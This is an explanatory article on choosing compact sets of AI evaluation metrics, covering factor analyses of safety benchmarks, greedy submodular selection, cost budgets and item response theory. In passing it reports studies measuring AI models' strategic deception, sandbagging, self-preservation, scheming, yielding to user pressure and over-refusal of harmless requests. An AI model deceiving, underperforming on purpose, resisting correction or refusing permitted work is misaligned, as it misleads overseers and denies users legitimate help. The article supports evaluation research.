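Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors within safety scores. They collected one answer from each model to each item and scored it using the benchmark's own method. They then estimated each model's underlying trait on each benchmark instead of using pass rates, allowing for how hard the items were and how sharply they separated models. They had complete data on all eight benchmarks for 134 models.

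They then ran a factor analysis, which estimates a few unobserved traits that could produce the correlations between the tests. Unlike a principal component analysis, it separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97 on a common index of fit, where the usual minimum is 0.95.

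| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal strictness** | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| **Truthfulness** | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| **Contextual harm** | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65.

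Some of the groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it is grouped with truthfulness. AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful requests, is grouped with a benchmark about health questions. The scoring methods may be part of the reason. All four strictness benchmarks use language models to score answers, while only the two contextual-harm benchmarks search for set phrases. Shared scoring mistakes will make two tests correlate more closely than their content justifies. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one method would show how much of the pattern remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise the pattern and are not validated traits.

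The number of factors is also uncertain. In a second analysis, of individual items, two factors scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity. Adding a second factor greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting. A third improved them further, by about half as much, and a fourth only a little. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two factors but cannot clearly decide between two and three.

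Petrova and Burden reached a different conclusion after testing 24 models on 904 scenarios. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming. Many applied pressure over several turns. In one, a user claims experience at a start-up accelerator to try to make the model withdraw its correct criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5.

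Almost all the behaviours rose and fell together, and 95% of the correlations between them were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden interpret the first component as a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. This factor had a correlation of 0.72 with a capability index in the 19 models that had one, so capability could account for about half of its variance.

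The general factor accounted for 93% of the variation in strategic deception but only about 5% in sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Most models scored near the maximum on sandbagging, so there was little variation to explain. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the general factor, at −0.11. Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may be in tension with general alignment, but with 24 models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3 would fit the data, so the result shows only that the general factor is a poor guide to self-preservation.

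### Why the two studies disagree

A single factor accounts for 47% of the variance in one analysis and 60% in the other, which is closer than the two conclusions suggest. The rest of the disagreement has several possible causes.

The two studies test different behaviours. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark on which models that refuse a lot do badly. None of Petrova and Burden's six categories covers unnecessary refusal. A single "better or worse" factor is easier to find when no tests favour opposite behaviours.

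The scoring differs too. In the behavioural study, one model graded every response on the same scale. If its grades favoured a certain style, such as careful answers with caveats, models with that style would score higher on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden compared its grades with those of human raters on 50 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.84, which supports the overall grades. But the grader and the human raters rarely agreed on which specific failures had occurred. A grader that gives sensible overall marks without reliably identifying failures could make different behaviours look more alike than they are. The eight benchmarks use separate scoring methods, which could instead make similar traits look different.

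The choice of models also matters. Petrova and Burden tested 24 widely used models from nine developers. Developers that invest in safety training probably improve many behaviours at once, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the general factor could come from this rather than from a single trait inside the models. The 134 models in the other study include many small and specialised ones, where safety training may be more uneven.

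A sample of 24 models also makes a second factor hard to detect. Petrova and Burden kept only components that explained more variance than the largest component in random data. A second component would have had to explain about 14% of the variance, but it explained 7.8%. This test could easily miss a real second factor of that size. The reported shares of variance imply an ED of about 2.6, which is very low for 37 behaviours but still more than 1.

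Running both sets of tests on the same models, with the same scorer, would settle much of this. Until someone does, an evaluator choosing a core set should assume there are several factors. Wrongly assuming several adds a test or two more than the set needs, which is a smaller mistake than wrongly assuming one and possibly missing a whole kind of failure.

### How double counting changes a ranking

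Overlap matters most when an evaluator averages metrics into one score, because the average then counts some traits more than once. Navasardyan and Davtyan measured this effect on their 51 models, using 12 benchmarks that included two pairs of near-duplicates. One pair, which correlated at 0.86, tests whether models can point to places in an image. The other, which correlated at 0.88, tests basic judgements about a scene, such as depth and relative position. Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each pair with its average, which left ten scores per model, and ranked the models again.

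Merging the pairs moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the ranking, though the models themselves hadn't changed. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model built for robotics, fell nine places, while the general-purpose model GPT-4o rose nine. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the new ranking is the correct one, since merging the pairs is also a choice about weights. An evaluator might have a good reason to count pointing twice, but should make that decision openly.

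First place can be especially sensitive to how benchmarks are chosen and weighted. Sha and Zhao applied 10,000 sets of random weights to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Removing only MMLU-Pro, the near-copy of BBH, dropped the leader to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

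Both examples come from capability tests, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests, where the problem may well be worse. Capability benchmarks usually correlate positively, so double counting mostly changes the order of models with similar scores. Safety tests can also correlate negatively, and averaging them can then cancel out the differences between models that the average is meant to show.

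### Trade-offs that look like duplicates

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combine HarmBench and SORRY-Bench with OR-Bench-Hard, which correlates negatively with both. The three pairwise correlations average −0.18, so the combined score has no consistent meaning. If the evaluator reverses the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the average correlation becomes 0.78 and the combined score ranks models consistently by strictness. But a model then gains points for refusing harmless requests, which no evaluator wants to reward.

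Sha and Zhao prove that changing the weights cannot fix this. If two metrics of equal variance have a correlation of ρ, no combination with positive weights can correlate with both of them at more than

√((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

This limit is 0.97 for H1 and H2 in the invented suite, so their average represents both well. It is 0.39 for H1 and O, which correlate at −0.7, so an evaluator should report those two separately.

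R² doesn't show whether two metrics duplicate each other or measure two sides of a trade-off. H1 predicts about half of the variation in O because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. O is still worth keeping, because the most interesting models are the exceptions that do well on both, as Fable 5.1 did in Anthropic's tests. Without O, readers couldn't distinguish such a model from one that refuses nearly everything.

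A negative correlation between two metrics does not always mean that improving one worsens the other. AHB, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles, correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA, but there is no obvious reason a model can't do well on both. Developers may have worked on one and neglected the other, or the scoring methods may produce the correlation. To test for a real trade-off, a researcher could train a model to do better on AHB and see whether its TruthfulQA score falls.

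### Correlations that reverse between groups

A correlation across all models can have the opposite sign within every group of similar models, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose two small models score 40 and 30 on test A and 30 and 40 on test B, while two large models score 80 and 70 on test A and 70 and 80 on test B. Within each size, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models it is 0.88, because the large models score higher than the small ones on both tests.

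Sha and Zhao found a real case in two capability benchmarks, MATH (mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). The benchmarks' rank correlation was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. The subset's different mix of model sizes explains much of the reversal but not all of it, because the correlation within the subset was still −0.63 after the researchers adjusted for size. Differences in how developers trained the models may account for the rest.

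Adjusting for general capability can also reveal a relationship that is not visible in the raw scores. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated capability from nine benchmarks outside their physical-AI suite and removed its effect from every score. Before the adjustment, a benchmark of spatial reasoning in video showed no correlation with one of perception across several images. Afterward, the two correlated at −0.36, which suggests that among models of equal general ability, those better at one tend to be worse at the other.

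Adjusting for general capability also helps identify true duplicates. It cut the average correlation in the suite from 0.49 to 0.25, so about half of the apparent overlap came from general capability. The two near-duplicate pairs still correlated at about 0.8, which is good evidence that the tests in each pair measure the same specific skill. Correlations between other pairs fell sharply, in one case from 0.73 to 0.20. Dropping one of that pair's tests as a duplicate would have lost information about models of similar ability.

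Reversals could affect safety metrics in the same way. Across many developers' models, those that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, because some developers make their models stricter than others do. Among successive models from one developer, better judgement could improve both scores and make the correlation between H1 and O positive. Before dropping a metric, an evaluator should therefore recompute its correlations by developer, size and release date, as far as the number of models allows. BBH and MMLU-Pro pass such a check, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups that Sha and Zhao examined. If the correlation between two metrics changes sign between groups, neither can replace the other, however high their overall correlation is.

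## Choosing which metrics to keep

An evaluator has to choose the metrics in a core set (the few to report every time) together, because the value of each depends on which others stay. Dropping whatever overlaps most with the rest doesn't work, since that would remove both H1 and H2 from the invented suite.

A suite of 40 metrics contains 658,008 possible sets of five, which a computer can check one by one, but about 848 million sets of ten. A common shortcut is greedy selection, which builds the set one metric at a time:

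1. Choose an objective, a formula that gives every possible set a value.
2. Starting from an empty set, calculate each metric's gain, meaning how much it would raise that value.
3. Add the metric with the largest gain.
4. Recalculate the gains of the remaining metrics, and repeat until every place is full.

The result is an ordered list, so an evaluator who later has room for only four metrics can keep the first four.

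### Four objectives

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compares four objectives. Two of them measure coverage, which is how well the core set predicts every metric in the suite, summed over metrics. The first is explained variance:

EV(S) = sum over all metrics j of R²(j from S)

Here S is the core set, and R²(j from S) is the share of metric j's variation that a linear regression on the metrics in S explains. Each metric in S predicts itself perfectly, so its R² is 1. If the estimated correlations are exact, the average R² for the metrics left out is (EV − k) ÷ (N − k), where EV is the explained variance, k is the size of S and N is the size of the suite. The set with the highest explained variance therefore gives the best linear predictions of the remaining metrics.

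Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing a few facilities, such as warehouses, so that every customer is near one. It credits each metric only with its best proxy, the single metric in the set that predicts it best:

FL(S) = sum over all metrics j of the largest s(i, j) for any i in S

The similarity s(i, j) can be the squared correlation between metrics i and j. In that case, facility location never exceeds explained variance, because a regression on several metrics explains at least as much as the best one of them alone.

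The other two objectives come from research on where to place sensors, and measure information instead of coverage. Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are when taken together. If scores follow a normal distribution, the set of a given size with the highest entropy is the one with the highest

H(S) = log det R(S)

where det R(S) is the determinant of the set's correlation table. The determinant is 1 when the metrics are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as one becomes predictable from the others. For two metrics with correlation r, it is 1 − r². Greedy selection with this objective always adds the metric that the current set predicts worst.

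Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones:

MI(S) = ½ log (det R(S) × det R(rest) ÷ det R(all))

The first metric chosen this way is the one that all the others together predict best.

Both information objectives can select metrics that are poor predictors. A test that produced random numbers would have high entropy given any other test's results, because nothing predicts it, but it would be useless for predicting anything else. Mutual information ranks easily predicted metrics first, and these are not necessarily good predictors either.

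### Filling three places in the invented suite

The table shows the gains for facility location with squared correlations.

| Metric | Gain at the start | Gain after H1 | Gain after H1 and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H1** | 2.39 | in the set | in the set |
| **H2** | 2.39 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **O** | 2.02 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| **T** | 1.16 | 1.07 | in the set |
| **D** | 1.38 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

H1 starts with a total of 2.39, made up of 1 for itself, 0.81 for H2, 0.49 for O and 0.09 for D. H2 has the same total, so the evaluator can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or evidence of validity. Once H1 is in the set, H2 adds only the 0.19 that H1 left unexplained.

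T and D then tie with a gain of 1.07 each. T raises its own coverage by 1 and that of D by 0.07 (from 0.09 to 0.16), while D raises its own coverage by 0.91 and that of T by 0.16. Smola shows that two metrics always tie if each improves only its own coverage and the other's. Smola breaks such ties by explained variance, which puts T first here (1.16 against 1.09). The order doesn't change the core set, because the other metric is chosen third either way, with a gain of 0.84. The core set is H1, T and D, with a coverage of 4.30 out of 5.

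Explained variance gives the same three metrics, H1, T and D, and almost the same value. Entropy also leads to them if H1 is picked first, but it gives no reason to start with H1, because every metric ties at the first step. O, T and D are the least correlated set of three and have the highest entropy, but they explain only about 52% of the variation in H1 and in H2, so they summarize the suite less well than H1, T and D.

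### Whether a refusal test covers over-refusal

The chosen set has no test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The calculation treats O as half covered because its correlation with H1 is −0.7, and squaring removes the minus sign. Evaluators can instead set negative correlations to zero, so that a metric counts as a proxy only if the same models do well on both tests. Smola does this in the main experiments, following Yao and colleagues.

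With negative correlations set to zero and the others left unsquared, H1 and H2 again tie for first place, at 2.20, and T and D again tie for second, at 1.10. But H1 no longer covers O at all, so adding O at the third step gains 1.00, compared with 0.60 for whichever of T and D is not yet chosen. The core set becomes H1, O and either T or D.

The selection depends on how negative correlations are treated, not on the squaring. Using absolute correlations again selects H1, T and D, while setting negative correlations to zero and squaring the rest again brings in O. The choice of similarity measure therefore determines whether over-refusal counts as already covered.

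In Smola's experiments, switching between the three measures caused no significant change in any comparison at 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 places. Those experiments used mostly capability scores, which usually correlate positively, so the sign of the correlation probably mattered little. In a safety suite with a correlation of −0.7, the choice of measure can remove a whole kind of test.

Setting negative correlations to zero is the better default for safety metrics, because it prevents one side of a trade-off from representing the other. The drawback is that O replaces either T or D. If the evaluator breaks that tie by explained variance, the suite keeps T and loses D, its only test of deception. A difference of 0.07 in explained variance is a poor reason to stop testing for deception, so the evaluator should break such ties by the severity of the harm.

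### Diminishing returns and the guarantee

None of the gains in the table increase from one step to the next. An objective is submodular if this holds for every possible set, meaning that a metric never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. Facility location is submodular because a new metric helps only where it is a better proxy than every metric already in the set, and the best existing proxy never gets worse as the set grows.

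This property limits how far greedy selection can fall short. Suppose the best possible set of k metrics has a value of B and the greedy set has so far reached G. Adding all k metrics of the best set would bring the value to at least B. Because returns diminish, at least one of those metrics must have a gain of (B − G) ÷ k or more. Greedy selection takes the largest gain available, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most

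(1 − 1/k)ᵏ × B,

which is always less than B ÷ e, or about 37% of B. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best value, a result that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978. With three places, the formula guarantees about 70%.

Greedy selection usually does much better than that. Checking all ten possible sets of three in the invented suite confirms that none beats H1, T and D. Smola made the same check on four real score matrices, and facility location averaged at least 98.8% of the best value on each. But the guarantee covers only the value that the evaluator calculates from estimated correlations. If those estimates are wrong, a set can be nearly optimal by that value and still predict new scores badly.

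Greedy selection has a weaker guarantee for explained variance, which is not submodular because picking one metric can increase the gain from another. Suppose scores on one test reflect both honesty and general capability. A capability test may be useless for predicting honesty by itself, but adding it to the first test lets a regression subtract the effect of capability. In Smola's data, 10% to 14% of gains grew after a pick. The guarantee then depends on the correlations, and for two places it averaged between 51% and 60% of the best value. The sets that greedy selection actually chose averaged at least 97.7% of the best value with three places.

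Ordinary greedy selection has no useful guarantee for either information objective. Adding a metric never raises log det R(S) above its starting value of 0, so the standard guarantee applies only after adding an arbitrary constant for each metric. Mutual information can fall as the set grows, and in the invented suite it falls whichever metric an evaluator adds to H1 and D.

### Seven selectors on 11 score matrices

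Smola compared the four objectives with three simpler methods on 11 score matrices. The first, the hub method, picks the benchmarks with the highest average correlation with all the others. The second uses principal components, and the third picks at random. For each matrix, Smola split the models 50 times, each time setting aside a tenth of them, choosing benchmarks using the rest, and using those benchmarks to predict the held-out models' other scores. All the methods used the same splits.

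The table gives the average R² on held-out models with five places, for four of the matrices.

| Score matrix | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects of the MMLU knowledge test** | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| **Text-embedding tasks** | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
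| **Nine merged leaderboards** | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| **Published scores of leading models** | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

The coverage objectives generally did best. Smola compared the methods with three, five and ten places, which gave 32 combinations of matrix and size. Facility location was never significantly worse than either information objective or any simple method, and was significantly better than each of them in 15 to 22 combinations. Explained variance beat facility location in six combinations, by at most 0.005. The 32 results are not independent, because some matrices share data, and Smola did not correct for multiple comparisons. But the direction was consistent and fits the reasoning about what each objective measures.

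On the merged leaderboards, mutual information led to a poor first pick, nearly always the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark that a language model grades. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks together predict that score with an R² of 0.95, but the score alone predicts the others with an R² of only 0.17. The usual first pick of explained variance, MMLU's astronomy questions, predicts the others with an R² of 0.53. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy for small sets, but that result turned out to depend on how rounding errors had broken a tie at entropy's first step.

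The hub method failed for a different reason. It never recalculates the gains, so it keeps adding subjects that its earlier picks already cover. With five MMLU subjects, it reached an R² of 0.875, which is worse than random selection. In the invented suite, it would choose H1, H2 and O. An evaluator who picks the "most representative" tests one by one, without checking them against each other, makes the same mistake.

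The selection method matters most when only a few tests can be kept. On the text-embedding tasks, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 when choosing one test, but by only 0.023 when choosing five, which was no longer significant. When a few general abilities drive most scores, almost any five tests capture them.

On the published scores of leading models, no method did significantly better than random selection at any size. Too few of those models share scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. The number of models also matters. When Smola used a tenth of the models from the merged leaderboards, or about 12, facility location fell to an R² of 0.137 and random selection to 0.142. With a tenth of the MMLU table, or about 545 models, facility location kept an R² of 0.918.

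Smola recommends facility location because it performs about as well as explained variance, has the better guarantee and gives results that people can check. On the MMLU subjects, for example, it always chose the same five. Professional psychology was the best proxy for 27 other subjects, a "miscellaneous" category for 21 and elementary mathematics for four. College mathematics and abstract algebra were not the best proxy for any other subject, but were chosen because the earlier picks covered them worst. An evaluator can publish these pairings with the core set so that readers can see which metric is supposed to cover each omitted one and object to an implausible match.

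### Compact suites built in 2026

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who built the large public score matrix, also developed BenchPress, which predicts the matrix's missing scores. BenchPress first rescales percentages to spread out those near 0 and 100. It then estimates each model's overall strength and each benchmark's difficulty, and uses two further factors to capture how particular models do on particular benchmarks. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

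A greedy search built a small set by repeatedly adding the benchmark that most reduced the median error across the whole matrix of scores. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), the Codeforces rating (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Using each model's scores on these five, where available, BenchPress recovered the public scorecards with a median error of 3.93 points. The error was 4.55 points with a set restricted to cheaper benchmarks.

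The median error of 3.93 is somewhat optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. Those scores make up at most 420 of the 2,604 entries, so they can lower the median only moderately.

A test on 27 newer models avoided the first problem. For each one, BenchPress used only scores from models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores, picked at random. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. But the known scores again counted as zero errors, which lowers the median more with ten than with five. For a model with 25 published scores, ten of the errors would be zero, so the median of all 25 would be the third smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors.

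Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their chosen sets clearly beat random ones at every size, but Smola did not beat random selection on leading models' published scores, taken from an earlier version of the same matrix. The two studies also used different prediction methods and measures of error, but the most important difference is probably that Smola tested the chosen sets on held-out models. The advantage that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found may therefore come partly from fitting the sets to the models already in the matrix.

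Navasardyan and Davtyan used a different rule to cut their 12 physical-AI benchmarks to four. They scored each candidate b as

U(b | S) = g(b) × (1 − R²(b from S)),

where g is the Gini coefficient, a measure of how unequal the models' scores are. They began with RefSpatial-Bench, which asks models to point to places in an image, and then added MindCube, VSI-Bench and BLINK. These four reached 78.5% of the total utility of all 12. Where2Place, the other pointing benchmark, had the second-highest Gini coefficient but entered only fifth, because RefSpatial-Bench already predicted much of it.

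The 78.5% does not mean that the four benchmarks predict 78.5% of the variation in the other eight. Like entropy, this rule adds benchmarks that the current set predicts badly, without checking whether they predict any others.

The Gini coefficient would also rank safety tests differently depending on whether the scores count passes or failures, because it divides the spread of the scores by their average. On the biological weapons test, 39 models score 100% and one scores 90%. The Gini coefficient of these pass rates is about 0.002, so the test would almost certainly rank last. The coefficient of the failure rates is 0.975, which would probably rank it first. An evaluator who wants to reward spread in safety scores should use the standard deviation, which is the same for passes and failures.

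The developer InfiX AI built a third suite to evaluate its own base model, cutting 44 candidate benchmarks to 23 (*InfiX-V1*, 2026). It first favored benchmarks that appeared in many of 24 other developers' reports, since readers can compare a score only if others publish it too. It then kept one benchmark from each group of near-copies and dropped benchmarks that were both rarely reported and noisy. For comparability, it kept four benchmarks that fell below the quality standard, including GPQA Diamond, but warned against reading much into small differences on them.

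InfiX AI compared this suite with 5,000 random ones and with one based on popularity alone. The popularity-only suite had more overlap than the average random suite (an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.38), and its ranking of models was less like the full pool's. The chosen suite cut the overlap to 0.35 and could reliably tell apart 74.6% of model pairs, compared with 71.8% for the average random suite. Both improvements are small, and more than 5% of random suites did at least as well on each measure. Checking quality mostly offset the harm done by selecting for popularity. Safety evaluators face the same risk, because AdvBench is among the most cited safety benchmarks and a suite based on citations would keep it whatever its faults.

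### What carries over to safety scores

These results come almost entirely from capability scores, so they don't show that five metrics are enough for a safety suite. Of the 133 benchmarks in the large public matrix, only one is named Safety, and it was among the five that contributed least to the main factor, which tracks general capability.

The argument for choosing metrics by coverage rather than information also applies to safety benchmarks, because its algebra holds for any table of scores. Safety benchmarks probably can't be compressed as much, though. Two principal components explain 90% of the variation among the 57 MMLU subjects, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain 77% of the variance in eight safety benchmarks. Factors and principal components are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a safety suite needs to keep a larger share of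 its metrics.

The chosen set also covers only the metrics that the evaluator includes in the calculation. Smola tested this by hiding one group of related benchmarks from the selection and then predicting that group's scores. On the text-embedding tasks and the merged leaderboards, the chosen set predicted the hidden group no better than a randomly selected set did. When the calculation included the group, but the set still couldn't contain any of its benchmarks, predictions on the text-embedding tasks improved significantly, by 0.04. An evaluator who chooses a core set using only refusal and truthfulness scores therefore has no reason to expect it to predict deception. As soon as some models have deception scores, the evaluator should include them in the calculation, even if the resulting set contains no deception test.

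Existing safety datasets differ in how far they can guide the choice of metrics. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have complete scores for 134 models, so the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.3 runs from about 0.14 to 0.45, which is precise enough to distinguish good proxies from poor ones. Petrova and Burden had only 24 models, so the interval for the same correlation runs from about −0.12 to 0.63. With so few models, an evaluator would do better to choose metrics by argument and use the correlations only to find obvious duplicates.

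Typical prediction errors are also too large for some safety decisions. An error of 4 percentage points hardly matters when models' scores range from 40% to 80%, but a proxy with that error can't show whether a model fails on 1% or 3% of harmful requests. A proxy can help track broad trends, but release decisions require the actual test.

### How many metrics to keep

Coverage rises with every metric added, so coverage alone can't determine how many to keep. One approach is to plot coverage against the number of metrics and stop where the curve flattens. Navasardyan and Davtyan did this with their measure of utility. A fifth benchmark would have raised the total utility from 78.5% to 85%, and the last four together added only 4.4 percentage points.

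The curve doesn't always have a clear bend. In the invented suite, with squared correlations, sets of one to five metrics cover 48%, 69%, 86%, 96% and 100% of the total. These percentages overstate how well a set predicts the metrics left out, because metrics in the set count as perfectly covered. H1, T and D cover 86%, but the average R² for the two missing metrics is only 0.65.

A stricter rule is to keep adding metrics until each one left out has a good enough proxy, such as one with an R² of at least 0.8. Three metrics aren't enough in the invented suite, because the best proxy for O has an R² of only 0.49. A set of four, H1, O, T and D, is enough because H1 predicts the omitted H2 with an R² of 0.81. With four metrics, the treatment of negative correlations also no longer changes the set.

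The 0.8 threshold is a matter of judgement, and noisy metrics may never reach it. Noise alone can limit R² to about 0.25 between two 100-item refusal tests of the same trait. Before keeping such a test as a separate metric, the evaluator should estimate how well a second version of the test would predict it, and compare the proxy's R² with that estimate.

Returns fall quickly on real data. In Smola's results, going from one place to five raised facility location's R² from 0.66 to 0.77 on the text-embedding tasks and from 0.32 to 0.61 on the merged leaderboards. Going from five to ten added only about 0.06 and 0.05. Evaluators can use such a curve to judge whether another metric is worth adding, but the purpose of the set comes first. If a release decision depends on six threshold tests, a curve that flattens at four does not justify dropping two of them.

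### When metrics differ in cost

Fixing the number of metrics makes little sense if one metric costs a hundred times as much as another. The evaluator can instead set a budget and repeatedly add the affordable metric with the largest gain per dollar. This can select a poor set if a cheap metric with a small gain uses up money needed for a much better one. The evaluator should compare the result with the best single metric that fits the budget, and keep whichever has the higher value. With facility location, this method guarantees at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the highest value possible within the budget.

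The cost of running each benchmark matters most when the budget is small. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. With a budget of 1% of all questions, Smola reached an R² of 0.836 by accounting for cost and 0.373 by ignoring it, while random selection reached 0.707. Taking the cheapest subjects first worked about as well at some slightly larger budgets, but lost most of its advantage once every benchmark also had a fixed setup cost. The unit used to measure cost also matters, because on HELM Lite, a suite of general capability tests, the number of test items had almost no relation to the amount of text that models had to process.

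Choosing safety metrics by gain per dollar tends to exclude tests of agents. Suppose the budget is $510 and H1, H2, O and T each cost $5 per model. D, the only test of deception, costs $500, roughly the price per model of an agent benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. With squared correlations, the method adds H1, T, O and H2 in turn, because each has a far higher gain per dollar than D. That costs $20 and leaves $490, which is not enough for D. The final coverage is 4.16, whereas H1, T and D would have cost exactly $510 and covered 4.30.

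### Starting from mandatory members

Making D mandatory fixes this. Greedy selection starts from D instead of an empty set, and the remaining $10 pays for H1 and T. Smola recommends mandatory benchmarks to protect against optimising for too narrow a set, and notes that they don't affect facility location's diminishing returns. The guarantee then applies to the coverage the other metrics add.

Threshold tests that every model passes have undefined correlations with other metrics. The evaluator can keep these mandatory tests in the set but leave them out of the correlation calculation. Other mandatory metrics should stay in the calculation.

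A softer option is to multiply each metric's coverage by a weight before summing. Facility location remains submodular as long as no weight is negative. Weights can correct double counting in the suite. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks, for example, dividing the weights of the five refusal tests by five would stop them from jointly outweighing the single truthfulness test. Weights can also reflect severity. With negative correlations set to zero, doubling the weight of D in the invented suite selects D, H1 and O, and D's inclusion no longer depends on a tie-break.

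Weights are easier to manipulate than a list of mandatory tests, because a small change to a weight can alter the set of metrics without anyone noticing. An evaluator who uses weights should publish them along with the set that equal weights would have produced.

Even when some metrics are mandatory, the choice of the others can still depend on how negative correlations are treated. In the core set of four where D and the biological weapons test are mandatory, the selection effectively starts from D, because the biological weapons test predicts the other metrics too poorly to affect the choice. H1 or H2 takes the third place. The fourth goes to T if correlations are squared and to O if negative correlations are set to zero. The evaluator should therefore decide whether a refusal test can cover over-refusal before running the selection, while it is still unclear which metric would benefit.

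## Shortening each test instead of dropping tests

An evaluator can keep every metric by running fewer items of each. In the earlier example, a budget of $510 could not pay for both the deception test D and all four cheap tests, but it could easily pay for them all if the evaluator ran only half of D's tasks. The score on D would then be less precise. How much precision a shortened test loses depends partly on which items it keeps, and evaluators can choose those items using item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing.

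### Difficulty, discrimination and information

A pass rate counts every item equally. Item response theory instead gives each AI model a number, θ, for its level of the trait, and gives each item two numbers. An item's difficulty, b, is the level of θ at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. The probability that a model passes is

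P = sigmoid(a(θ − b)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Researchers usually scale θ so that the average model is at 0 and most models fall between −2 and 2. On a refusal test, θ is how strongly a model tends to refuse harmful requests, and a difficult item is a request that even fairly strict models answer.

The evaluator first calibrates the test by running many models on all the items and estimating every a, b and θ. For a new model, the evaluator keeps each item's a and b fixed and finds the θ that best fits the model's answers. Because the formula accounts for item difficulty, two models can answer different items and still get comparable values of θ.

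An item's information measures how much it helps to pin down a model's θ:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information peaks at a²/4, when the model has an even chance of passing. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

In an invented example, a fairly strict model (θ = 1) responds to two harmful requests from a refusal test, one disguised as fiction and one stated bluntly.

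| Item | a | b | P at θ = 1 | Information at θ = 1 | Information at θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disguised request** | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| **Blunt request** | 1 | −2 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.25 |

For this model, the disguised request provides 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information and the blunt one provides 1² × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045, so it would take about 22 blunt requests to replace one disguised request. For a lax model with θ = −2, the blunt request provides 25 times as much information as the disguised one.

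Adding up information assumes that models' answers to different items are related only through θ. Ten rewordings of one request break this assumption, because a model that complies with one will probably comply with the rest. *Enough is enough*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the effect under simplifying assumptions. If the correlation that remains between items after accounting for θ averages r, then n items give only as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. On Omni-MATH, a mathematics test with about 1,000 questions, the post's best estimate of r was 0.0008, which makes the whole test equivalent to about 560 independent questions. If r were 0.1, a test of any length would give no more information than ten independent questions.

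### Fixed and adaptive short tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same items. An evaluator can build one by repeatedly adding the item that most reduces the standard errors of θ across the calibration models.

An adaptive test chooses items while the model is taking it:

1. Start by assuming that the model is average (θ = 0).
2. Give it the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of θ.
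3. Re-estimate θ from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to track language models' capabilities during training. On the MMLU knowledge test, it gave steadier scores than randomly chosen items did and better predicted the models' ranks on a related test, while using a fiftieth as many items.

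Adaptive tests usually give more information per item, but their raw pass rates can't be compared across models, because stricter models get harder items. The items also have to run one after another, which is slow if each is a long agent task. A fixed test is easier to publish, rerun and check.

### Results on eight safety benchmarks

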